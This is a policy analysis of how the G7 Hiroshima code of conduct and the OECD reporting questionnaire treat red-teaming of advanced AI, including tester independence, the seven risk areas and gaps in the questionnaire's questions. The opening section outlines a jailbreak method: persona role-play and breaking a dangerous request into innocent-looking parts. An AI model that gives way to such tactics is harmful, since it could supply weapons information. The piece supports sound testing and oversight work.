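# Red-teaming in the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and the OECD reports on it

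## Red-teaming, the G7 code and the OECD's part in it

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. The first action concerns testing, both by a developer's own staff and by independent outsiders, and red-teaming is the only testing method named there. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has run a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the code. Both the code and the questionnaire came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a wider G7 project on rules for advanced AI.

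### Red-teaming, benchmarks and audits

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful behaviour, dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas. If it refuses, she might ask again while posing as a novelist, then as a safety officer, then split the request into small questions that each look innocent. If one of these approaches works, she records the exact steps, and the developer can try to fix the weakness and have her test it again.

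Red teams often combine a company's own safety researchers with outside contractors, according to TDWI's *AI Red Teaming* (2026), a trade-press introduction. Microsoft's red team, which had worked on more than 100 of the company's products by the time it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), tries to imitate real attacks on the whole system, including the software around the model. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI in real use, describes public exercises in which ordinary people attack a system under controlled conditions to find risks that experts might miss.

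A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can run it on two models and compare the scores. But as TDWI points out, a model can do well on every benchmark in its test suite and still behave badly on an input the suite doesn't include, and hostile users look for such inputs. Red-teamers try to find them first. Their results aren't comparable in the way benchmark scores are, because what they find depends on their skill, their hours and the access they had. If they find nothing, the system may be safe or the attack may have been weak. Readers therefore learn very little from the bare statement that a company red-teams its models.

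The term "red-teaming" is also loose. It came to AI from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the adversary against an organisation's defences. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider coaxing a chatbot with clever prompts closer to stress-testing software than to that older practice. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent industry exercises and a large body of research and found that much remained unclear about what the term covers. They think red-teaming can be valuable, but warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The G7 code does not define the term, so it can apply both to an afternoon's work by three employees and to a three-month campaign by outside weapons specialists.

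An audit is a check by outsiders against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits of the leading developers, in which the auditor would evaluate a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its claims about safety and security. Both tasks require deep access to information that is not public. A red-teamer, who may work for the developer, tries to make a system fail and needs no standard to do so. An auditor could check the developer's claim that this testing took place by asking to see the logs.

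Developers often publish the test results for a particular model in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and limits. Reports to the OECD are broader. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes their aim as a "bird's-eye view" of how an institution develops and deploys AI. Each organisation writes its own report, so the reports are not audits.

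### Why neither the G7 nor the OECD can bind a company

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *G7 (Group of Seven)*, it has no treaty or constitution and no permanent offices or staff. The presidency passes from one member to the next each year, and its holder (Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026) sets the priorities. The meetings produce joint declarations. The German Federal Ministry of Health writes in its introduction *The Group of Seven* that G7 decisions are not legally binding, but that many other countries and international organisations look to them because of the members' combined weight. Since the declarations do not bind the governments that issue them, they can hardly bind companies that had no part in them.

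Unlike the G7, the OECD has a permanent secretariat. It also has 38 member countries, including all seven G7 states, and a Council that adopts legal instruments. The Council's Decisions bind only member states, and not those that abstain. Its Recommendations are not binding, although the OECD expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to follow them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is therefore not binding. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G7 built its code on the principles it set out. In it the Council also calls on "all AI actors", including companies, to put the principles into practice, but they are not obliged to. The G7 wrote the code itself, so the code is not an OECD instrument. The G7 then turned to the OECD because it has permanent staff who can design a form, collect the answers and publish them.

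### From Hiroshima to the questionnaire

The process began with two sentences in paragraph 38 of the communiqué that the G7 leaders issued at their Hiroshima summit on 20 May 2023. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (another intergovernmental initiative), and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. Their suggested topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation, but not testing.

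On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and the code, both of which include testing and red-teaming under their first heading. The leaders called on developers to commit to applying the code. On 1 December the G7 digital ministers combined the two texts with an OECD report on generative AI and some joint projects in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". They also planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the code.

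The G7 had promised monitoring tools in the code itself, and the Italian presidency was responsible for getting them built. In the Trento declaration of 15 March 2024, the G7 ministers undertook to develop, with the OECD's support, ways of monitoring how organisations that commit "on a voluntary basis" apply the code. An annex to the declaration says the purpose was to foster accountability and to understand the code's "impact and effectiveness". That is a fairly demanding aim for a voluntary form, and a useful standard for judging the later reports.

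The OECD drafted the form with advice from business, universities and civil society. It tested the draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024). The participants included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

On 7 February 2025 the OECD opened the finished questionnaire, which it calls a reporting framework. Its announcement named 13 companies that had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and set 15 April as the first deadline. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the first round produced 25 reports. Governments outside the G7 also support the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in its "Friends Group" as of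 January 2026. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, a simpler form, in Paris on 28 May 2026, and asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next review to submit reports by 1 September.

### Principles for all AI actors, a code for developers

The guiding principles and the code are easy to confuse because they came out on the same day and have the same 11 headings in the same order, with one small difference in wording. They differ in their intended audience and level of detail.

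The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* mentions only developers in its title, but its principles "should apply to all AI actors", including those who deploy and use advanced AI. In December 2023 the ministers clarified this in a separate document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. It repeats the 11 headings, to be applied "as relevant and appropriate", and adds a twelfth on responsible use, with digital literacy as the main example. The ministers conceded there that only developers can apply some of the elements. The code of conduct applies only to developers.

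The October principles mention red-teaming once, as an example of a testing method. The December document has little beyond the headings and doesn't mention red-teaming. The code mentions it twice, and only the code lists risks for testers to examine and calls for publishing what red-teaming found. The principles apply both to a hospital that buys a chatbot and to the company that trained the underlying model, but the code applies only to the company.

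The OECD (2026) has since extended the questionnaire, in version 2.0, beyond large model developers to smaller developers and deployers. It still presents the reports as a way of monitoring the code. Some organisations will therefore describe how they follow a code that was not written for them, and a few may have no model of their own to red-team.

### What "voluntary" means

The G7 labelled the code "voluntary guidance", and its wording fits that label. The word "must" appears once, in a sentence about states' obligations under human rights law. Provisions for developers usually use "should", often qualified by "as appropriate". The G7 also presented the code as something to follow while governments work out more lasting rules of their own.

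An organisation may endorse the code in a public statement, but there is nothing to sign. The ministers noted in December 2023 that some organisations had already endorsed it. A developer may also follow the code without telling anybody, or ignore it. Nothing in the text would let a court or regulator enforce an endorsement.

Answering the questionnaire brings a few light obligations. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to attest that its information is true to the best of its knowledge, answer every question and report again within 12 months. The OECD's Secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that every question is answered and that the links work, but it "will not assess or verify the substance". If an organisation commits to the code and completes the form, the OECD publishes its name, logo and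 report on a web page, but says that a listing there is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

The only sanction is removal from the page. An organisation can be removed for missing the annual update, failing to respond to a request for more information, giving untrue information, or acting inconsistently with its own report. The last ground could matter in principle, but the Secretariat does not examine the substance of submissions, so a journalist, researcher or former employee would probably have to discover the problem. The OECD does reserve the right to follow up by requesting supporting material that is not made public.

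A voluntary report can still be worth reading. Bogen and colleagues argue that public reports signal which risks an organisation takes seriously and let companies, customers and researchers compare approaches. They also concede that public reporting is unlikely to ensure thorough risk management by itself. For example, a company's statement that it "conducts regular red-teaming" will pass every check the Secretariat makes, whether fifty specialists do the work or nobody does. Only the detail in the company's answer can help a reader tell which is the case.

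This section covers what the G7 and the OECD ask developers to do and disclose about red-teaming, and what a reader learns about an organisation's testing from its answers.

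## What the code asks of developers' testing

Five of the code's 11 actions concern testing. Action 1 covers the tests themselves, Action 2 weaknesses that outsiders find after release, Action 3 publishing results, Action 4 sharing them among developers, governments and researchers, and Action 10 technical standards. Together they fill about three pages, and the provisions that matter most for red-teaming take up half a dozen sentences.

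### From the first test to the published results

Under Action 1, the G7 asks developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, before and after release. This "includes employing diverse internal and independent external testing measures". The G7 asks developers to combine several evaluation methods, such as red-teaming, and then take appropriate steps to address the risks and vulnerabilities they find.

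Testing should take place in secure environments, which the G7 does not describe. Presumably this means that outsiders cannot access an unfinished model, and that testers securely store any dangerous answers they get from it, such as how to culture a pathogen. Developers should test at several checkpoints, in particular before they deploy a system or put it on the market. They should try to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone who finds a fault can trace its cause. They should also document these measures and keep the technical documentation current. Under the same heading in its guiding principles, the G7 asks for traceability but does not mention secure environments, checkpoints or documentation.

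Action 2 covers the period after release, when developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. The G7 suggests that developers help users and other outsiders find and report flaws, for instance through bounties (payments for reported flaws), contests or prizes. If a developer has a channel for such reports, a diverse set of people should be able to use it.

Action 3 calls for a transparency report with "meaningful information" for every significant new release. The G7 gives four examples of its contents: details of the evaluations, the system's abilities and limits, a discussion of its effects on safety and society, and "the results of red-teaming". This refers to the red-teaming a developer does to judge whether a model is fit to leave the development stage. A report that said only that red-teaming took place would fall short of the last example, which covers what the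 red team found.

Under Action 4, developers should share with industry, governments, civil society and academia their evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This would seem to include a red team's log of successful attacks. But the action ends with a line on safeguarding intellectual property, which a developer could cite to keep the log private. In Action 10, the G7 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and to use them where appropriate, including when they develop their testing methods.

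### The seven risk areas

The last part of Action 1 is a list of risks for testers to examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A system might make it easier to design, acquire or use such weapons, including for people who don't act for any state.
- **Offensive cyber capabilities.** A system might find or exploit weaknesses in software. The G7 adds that the same abilities can be useful for defence and may belong in a product.
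- **Health and safety.** This includes the effects of a system's interactions and its use of tools, for example if it can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication.** Models might copy themselves or train other models.
- **Societal risks, and risks to individuals and communities.** The examples are harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law.
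- **Threats to democratic values and human rights.** The examples are disinformation and, for a second time, harm to privacy.
- **Chain reactions.** A single event might do considerable damage to a whole city, a whole field of activity or a whole community.

These areas call for different red teams. A weapons test needs a few specialists who know which details are dangerous, while a test for bias benefits from many people who speak different languages and recognize different insults. It is hard to see how anyone would red-team a model for chain reactions, because the outcome depends so much on what the model connects to. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it "tests for the risks in the code". The developer can also leave areas out, because the list applies only "as appropriate". The maker of a small translation model may sensibly skip radiological weapons, but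 the G7 doesn't ask it to disclose or explain the omission.

Much of this list seems to come from voluntary commitments that seven American companies made in July 2023. The Biden administration published them in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), along with a promise to work with allies on an international code. The companies named five areas for their red teams: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; system interaction and tool use; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. All five reappear in the G7's list, partly word for word, including the remark about defensive uses of cyber skills. The G7 added nuclear weapons, models that train other models, and two whole areas, democratic values and chain reactions. Its wording is also weaker. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming", to giving "significant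 attention" to the five areas, and to offering bounties, contests or prizes. They also committed to publishing reports, which should include the results of adversarial testing. The G7 mentions red-teaming as an example, drops the word "significant", and asks organisations only to consider bounties. One likely reason is that the companies were speaking for themselves, and only about models more powerful than any then on the market, whereas the G7 was addressing organisations that had agreed to nothing. The American text is hardly clearer about who the outsiders should be. It mentions "independent domain experts", but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology.

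### How firmly the G7 asks

The G7 did not word all of these requests equally strongly. The table ranks them from the firmest to the weakest.

| Request | Key words | What the wording leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test in secure environments and at several checkpoints | "should" | The number of checkpoints, and their timing apart from the one before release |
| Publish a transparency report on each significant new release | "should include" | Which releases are significant |
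| Use internal and independent external testing | "includes employing", under the heading "take appropriate measures" | Which measures are appropriate |
| Make data, processes and decisions traceable | "should seek to enable" | Whether the attempt succeeds |
| Examine the seven risk areas | "commit to devote attention", "as appropriate" | Which areas, and how much attention |
| Put red-teaming results in the transparency report | "should include, for example" | Whether to include them |
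| Share evaluation reports | "as appropriate" | What to share, and with whom |
| Help write and use standards for testing methods | "encouraged to", "where appropriate" | Whether to take part |
| Offer bounties, contests or prizes | "encouraged to consider, for example" | Nearly everything |

The order is a matter of judgement, and the position of the seven risk areas is the most debatable. "Commit" is ordinarily a stronger verb than "should", but here organisations commit only to attention, which nobody can measure, and "as appropriate" weakens the promise further. The verb is also odd in a document that nobody signs. It may be left over from the White House text, in which companies did make commitments.

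Red-teaming has no row of its own because the G7 never asks for it outright. Action 1 gives it as an example of a method, and Action 3 gives its results as an example of what to publish. A developer could combine benchmarks with an outside audit, publish the findings, and reasonably claim to have followed every sentence of the code. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since red-teaming is the only method they named. Still, leaving red-teaming out of a report to the OECD doesn't by itself put a company at odds with the code.

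The code's wording on external testing is somewhat firmer. It joins internal "and" independent external measures, so a developer that tests only with its own staff does less than the wording describes. But in the preamble the G7 asks organisations to follow all the actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so a developer that considers its system harmless can argue that its own staff are enough.

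### "Diverse", "enough" and "unreasonable"

The word "diverse" could apply to the tests or to the people who run them. Grammatically, it modifies "testing measures". On that reading, a developer complies if the same four engineers run a benchmark, an automated attack tool and a week of manual probing. But the sentence also calls for a combination of methods, so "diverse" is redundant if it refers only to methods. It could instead mean that the testers should differ in profession, language or background. This fits the risk list better, because a chemist and a Swahili-speaking teacher will find different faults. In Action 2, the G7 applies the word to people when it says who should be able to report vulnerabilities, but that doesn't settle its meaning in Action 1. An organisation can use either sense in its report, so readers need to check which one it has chosen.

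The G7 also doesn't say how much testing is enough. It mentions no hours, no number of testers or attempts, and no level of access, such as whether testers should get a version of the model without its safeguards. The only guide is the size of the risk, which developers estimate themselves. This is partly excusable, because nobody in 2023 could have justified a figure, and the White House text from that summer called evaluation and red-teaming "an open area of scientific inquiry". But the G7 could have asked developers to disclose how many hours they spent on testing and what access testers had, without requiring a set number of hours.

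The code is even vaguer about when test results should stop a release. Under the code, tests should help ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", and the red-teaming in Action 3 is meant to judge whether a model is fit to move on. In the preamble, the G7 also tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and calls such systems unacceptable. So some results should stop a release, but the G7 does not specify them or say who decides.

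If a red team gets usable help with a toxin in 3 out of 1,000 attempts, the developer could cancel the release, add a filter and test again, sell the model only to vetted laboratories, or launch it on schedule because the information is already in textbooks. It could defend any of these choices from the code's text. The adjectives "reasonable" and "substantial" can also conflict. A developer might find a substantial risk reasonable if the benefits were large enough, but the preamble would still rule it out.

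### Who counts as an independent outsider

The G7 presumably meant "independent" to add something to "external", but did not write down what. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a post by Longpre and Appel on the website of a Stanford research centre, places evaluations on a scale according to the tester's tie to the company that provides the system. In-house work is first-party, work under a contract is second-party, and work without any contractual relationship is third-party. Longpre and Appel add that there are grey areas all along the scale. Four kinds of tester show how broadly the G7's phrase can be read.

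A developer might hire a security firm, under a secrecy agreement, to attack an unreleased model. The firm is external, and its work is second-party. It has a reputation to protect, and a contract can give it things volunteers rarely get, such as early access and long working sessions with the engineers. But the developer chooses the firm, sets its tasks, decides whether to hire it again and controls what anyone else learns. Action 1 does not exclude this arrangement. The secrecy need not conflict with Action 3 either, because the developer can publish the results itself, but outsiders then cannot check whether it published all of them.

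A government testing institute is closer to "independent" in the ordinary sense, because it has no product to sell and its budget doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Its access to models may still depend on that goodwill. Unless the law requires access, the institute tests the models that the company hands over, for as long as the company allows. The institute may also have its own reasons to keep findings quiet, especially on weapons, and a government that wants its national AI industry to succeed has some stake in the results.

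In a public jailbreak contest, anyone can try to talk a model past its safeguards, and the developer pays for successes. The developer doesn't choose the participants, which supports their independence, but it does choose the target behaviours, the rules and the prizes. The G7 code mentions contests under Action 2, as a measure for the period after deployment. A contest on a product already on sale therefore contributes to Action 2 but not to the testing before release in Action 1. A contest on an unreleased model could count under Action 1, though mainly as a test of safeguards, and it would reveal little about whether the model can copy itself.

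A customer's own trial has the weakest claim to count under Action 1, which concerns testing that developers employ. A bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it has its own money at stake and no reason to flatter the supplier, but the developer has not employed the bank to test anything. The bank wants to know whether the chatbot leaks account details, not whether it would help someone build a weapon, and it will probably keep its findings to itself. The trial would have a better claim if the developer had arranged it, agreed on the risks to examine and received the findings.

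A company could list at least the first three of these, and perhaps the bank's trial, under "independent external testing". To tell them apart, a reader needs to know who chose the testers, who paid them, what access they had and who decides what gets published.

### Testers whom nobody hired

The G7 mostly treats outside testing as something a developer arranges. But many flaws are found by researchers or users who have no link to the company and probe a public product. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) is a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, including Longpre. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the paper argues that such people need legal protection and somewhere to send their findings, and mostly have neither.

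The legal problem is that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and on a broad reading both cover what a careful tester does. A researcher who sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts to measure how often it fails might break the terms she accepted. Longpre and Appel want companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke published rules of engagement.

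Researchers who find a flaw may have no suitable place to report it. Many companies provide only an email address, and those with bounty programmes often limit them to security flaws, which excludes problems such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Because the same flaw often appears in several companies' systems, reporting it to one company may leave the others exposed. The paper therefore proposes a standard form that records the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it, and a coordination centre to send each report to every affected company. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers now tell only one developer or nobody.

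The code meets part of this objection. In Action 2 the G7 favours channels for reporting vulnerabilities "where appropriate", and in Action 4 it wants developers to tell one another about attempts to defeat safeguards. But it offers testers no legal protection. Although the G7 could not have granted immunity in a voluntary code, it could have asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers. Without that promise, the outsiders with the fewest ties to a developer run the greatest legal risk.

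### The case for loose wording, and the missing update

The G7 had reasons to be vague. The code's preamble accepts that different jurisdictions will apply the actions in their own ways. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), a study by two legal scholars in Japan, describes how their approaches differed. The European Union had passed a binding AI Act and Canada was then drafting its own law, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter rules for each sector. Defining who counts as an independent tester might have clashed with one of these systems, whereas a looser text can serve as common guidance for all of them. Japan has already built the Hiroshima principles into its guidelines for business. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that voluntary codes can also have legal effects, for instance when a private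 contract refers to one or a court considers one in a liability case.

The other reason is that the technology changes quickly. The G7 did not strictly define "advanced AI systems", probably because it wanted to keep up with later technology, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa. It called the code a "living document". A detailed protocol for red-teaming the chatbots of 2023 would have become outdated once companies began to sell agents that browse, write software and act for their users.

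The same two scholars also argue that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They propose a glossary of agreed terms, a standard format for transparency reports, certification for high-risk systems and repeated audits. Their main worry about definitions is which systems count as advanced, but the same problem applies to "independent". A judge using the code in a liability case would have to work out what that word means before deciding whether a company had done what the G7 asked.

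Flexibility is a good reason to avoid fixed numbers of hours or testers, which would go out of date, but a much weaker reason to leave words undefined. "Independent" could be defined without requiring anyone to use independent testers, and a request to state who paid the testers would fit any legal system.

The code is meant to be a living document, and in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders promised that it would be "reviewed and updated as necessary". There is no sign that they have updated it. Japan's communications ministry lists the official Hiroshima documents, and the only version of the code in the copy of that list on CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an American advocacy group, is from October 2023. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) still offered that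 version for download in August 2026. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers commended the revised questionnaire but mentioned no change to the code. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), a post on the OECD's AI website, still linked to the original code and its 11 actions on 23 November 2026.

The OECD has revised the questionnaire, partly because of the spread of AI agents, so it is now more up to date than the code it is based on. The ministers' concerns have also changed. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), the chair's statement from their online meeting of 20 October 2026 refers to unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over AI systems. The 2023 list has no such entry, and the closest is self-replication. On testing, the ministers discussed measures that developers could take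 at every stage, including before a system reaches the market, which is close to what Action 1 set out in 2023.

### Six questions for every report

The code is vague, but its sentences on testing have enough detail for a checklist for reading the organisations' reports to the OECD. Each of the six questions below is based on particular words in the code.

1. **Who tests?** Action 1 speaks of "diverse internal and independent external" testing. A useful answer names the teams or outside bodies, or at least describes their number and expertise.
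2. **How independent are they?** This rests on the word "independent" in the same sentence. Since the G7 does not define it, the answer has to supply the facts about selection, payment, access and publication.
3. **When do they test?** According to Action 1, testing should happen "at several checkpoints", in particular before release. "Regularly" is not an answer, but "before each launch and again after every major update" is.
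4. **For which risks?** In Action 1 organisations "commit to devote attention" to the seven areas. A good answer says which of them the testers examined and which they left out.
5. **With what results?** Action 3 includes "the results of red-teaming" among the contents of a transparency report. Results can be failure rates, examples of successful attacks or a plain statement that the testers found nothing serious in a given number of hours.
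6. **What did the developer decide?** Under Action 1 testing should "inform action" on the risks it reveals, and developers should be able to trace the decisions they made. An answer might describe a delayed launch, a new filter or a feature that the company dropped.

The checklist is stricter than the code about what developers should publish. The G7 wants developers to do all these things in some form, but it asks them to publish only some of them, and it asks for red-teaming results in reports on individual releases. An organisation that describes its general practices in its OECD report may have put its results in a system card. If the report links to a card that contains the results, they are public, though the reader has to follow the link to find them.

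A sentence such as "Outside experts red-team our models before launch" partly answers the third question, since it names one checkpoint, and begins to answer the first. It leaves out who chose or paid the experts, what they looked for, what they found and whether anything changed as a result.

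## The OECD questionnaire of 2025 and its questions on testing

Version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire has 39 questions, seven of which directly concern red-teaming. In 2024 the OECD piloted a longer draft, which had questions on testing that were in some ways more probing. Comparing the two versions with the code shows which of the G7's requests organisations had to address in their reports.

### The pilot of 2024

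According to the OECD, a task force of 17 organisations informed the questionnaire's design. Its members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and research bodies such as the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Several companies therefore helped to shape questions that they would later answer. Involving them made some sense because developers know what they can disclose, but they had little reason to press for awkward questions. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 later submitted a report. Meta and Mistral AI did not report in the first round.

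The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to both the OECD's call for participants and its later findings. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start, which is probably a mistake. The 20 participants came from five G7 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Canada) and five others (Switzerland, Spain, the Netherlands, Israel and Denmark). France and Italy were the only G7 countries without participants, although Italy held the presidency that year.

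The OECD kept the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid. As a result, nobody outside can compare what a company wrote in private that summer with what it published the following spring. The OECD did publish the participants' requests for changes, in the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024):

- Fourteen wanted it to merge repetitive questions.
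- Thirteen wanted more freedom in formatting, such as bullet points and links.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms, among them "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks".
- Six wanted a closer match with other voluntary schemes, such as the White House commitments.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these worried about exposing commercially sensitive information.

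The OECD acted most visibly on the first request. It cut the numbered questions from 53 in the draft to 39 in the final form, though some of the reduction comes from combining questions. Question 1e, for example, combines three separate questions, and 2g has five numbered parts. The OECD did not set a word limit or define "unreasonable risks" in the form, although nine participants had asked for a definition. In question 1a, it instead invites each organisation to describe how it defines them.

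### Seven sections, mostly free text

Version 1 of the questionnaire, formally the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections. They cover identifying risks (eight questions), managing risks and information security (eight), transparency (five), governance and incidents (eight), labelling AI content (two), safety research (four) and benefits to society (four). All the questions on red-teaming are in the first three sections. Each section heading gives the numbers of the related actions in the code but, unlike the draft, the form does not reproduce their text.

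Only question 1d, on the use of incident reports, has a yes-or-no answer. Organisations answer the rest in open text boxes, and at the end they tick a box to confirm that the information is truthful to the best of their knowledge.

The reports have no length limit, and their lengths vary widely. In a table of 24 reports, Bogen and colleagues list one of 9 pages, from a small German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI, and one of 60, from Microsoft. Length is a poor guide to content. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that marked several sections as not applicable. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the reporting companies, many of whom had been unsure how much detail to give.

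Organisations can write much of a report without consulting their red team. In *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a guide for reporting organisations by the same three scholars, a manager at the Japanese telecoms company KDDI says that staff used a generative AI model to draft answers from public sources "within seconds", and people then checked the text. This is a reasonable way to save time, and it keeps confidential material out of the answers, as the OECD had advised. But a report written this way will contain few facts about testing that the company had not already published.

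### Seven questions beside the code

The table lists each question related to red-teaming with the part of the code it comes from. The last column shows what an organisation can leave out while still answering the question.

| Question | What the OECD asks | Where it comes from in the code | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c | How the organisation conducts testing, "e.g., red-teaming", to judge whether a model is fit to leave development | Action 1: "diverse internal and independent external testing measures"; Action 3: results of red-teaming done for this purpose | The findings, and the distinction between internal and external testing |
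| 1e | Whether it uses risk metrics, and "with what caveats"; whether a diverse set of people can report flaws; whether it rewards them | Action 1: "a combination of methods for evaluations"; Action 2: "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | The scores, and what the rewards cover |
| 1f | Whether it uses "external independent expertise" on risks, and how; whether third parties can report problems | Action 1: "independent external testing"; Action 2: discovery of flaws by third parties and users | Whether the outsiders test anything, and the facts that would show their independence |
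| 2b | "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" | Action 1: testing should "inform action" | Any particular decision |
| 2c | When testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all, and how" | Action 1: testing "in secure environments" and "at several checkpoints" | The checkpoints |
| 3a.iii | Which kinds of information its public documents contain, such as "results of red-teaming or other testing" | Action 3: "the results of red-teaming" as an example of what to publish | The results |
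| 3b | How it shares the outcome of risk evaluations with other organisations, governments and researchers | Action 4: sharing evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | What it shared, and with whom in particular |

Question 1c is the main question on testing. Its phrase about a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" comes from Action 3, where the G7 gives the results of red-teaming as an example of what a developer should publish. The OECD instead asks how the organisation conducts the testing, without asking for the results. A company can therefore answer in full by describing its method and leave out everything the testers found. The OECD also doesn't ask what finding would make a model unfit, or who decides. Because red-teaming is again only an example, a company that runs only benchmarks can answer 1c without mentioning red-teaming.

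The OECD's pilot draft, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), was more exact about testing. Participants first ticked the kinds of testing they used, with separate boxes for red-teaming and independent external tests, and then described each of the two in its own text box. In version 1, the OECD included red-teaming under "testing" and moved outside experts to question 1f, which no longer requires them to test anything. For example, a law professor who sits on a company's ethics board and comments on its risk policy twice a year is external, has expertise, and may well be independent. The company can therefore answer yes to 1f even if she has never used its model.

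Question 1f also does little to clarify the word "independent", which the G7 had left undefined. A company that answers yes implies that its outsiders are independent, but the OECD doesn't ask who chose them, who paid them, what access they had or who controlled publication. The question includes the word "how", so a company can volunteer those facts.

The three questions in 1e share one box, so a company might write at length about its bug bounty and forget the metrics. The request for caveats is good, though. In the draft, the OECD had asked about the limitations of quantitative evaluations, and it later extended the question to qualitative measures. This is one of the few places in the form where the OECD invites companies to describe the weaknesses of their own testing.

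Question 2b also improved between the two versions. The draft first asked participants to say yes or no to whether their testing informed action, and hardly anyone would answer no. The final version asks how it does so, which is better because a company could describe a delayed launch or a feature it dropped. It could also describe its approval process, though, and nothing in the wording favors the first kind of answer. The draft's question on secure environments was also yes-or-no, and the "if at all" in 2c makes it easier to admit that some testing happens elsewhere. But the OECD removed a separate question about the checkpoints at which developers evaluate their systems. The "when" in 2c is a poor substitute because it applies only to the secure environments.

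Question 3a.iii is the closest the OECD comes to requesting red-teaming results, but it only asks organisations which items on a list their public documents contain. "All of the above" is a complete answer. Because the relevant item includes the words "or other testing", a company that publishes its benchmark scores but not its red team's findings can truthfully claim it. In the draft, red-teaming results had their own tick-box, and participants could add links to them at the end of the section.

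In question 3b, a company can also describe its channels, such as conferences, working groups and meetings with officials, without describing any information shared through them. Question 4e partly makes up for this by asking how organisations share information about vulnerabilities and misuse. Neither question mentions dangerous capabilities, although Action 4 does.

The largest omission is the list of seven risk areas. In the pilot, the OECD printed the list and asked participants how they identified those risks. In version 1, it asks about "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse". Other questions still cover harmful bias, privacy, human rights and disinformation, but the form doesn't mention biological weapons, the use of AI for cyberattacks or self-replication. A developer could complete it without learning that the G7 wanted developers to consider whether their models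 could help someone make a pathogen. Two points on the six-point checklist, when developers test and for which risks, have no question of their own.

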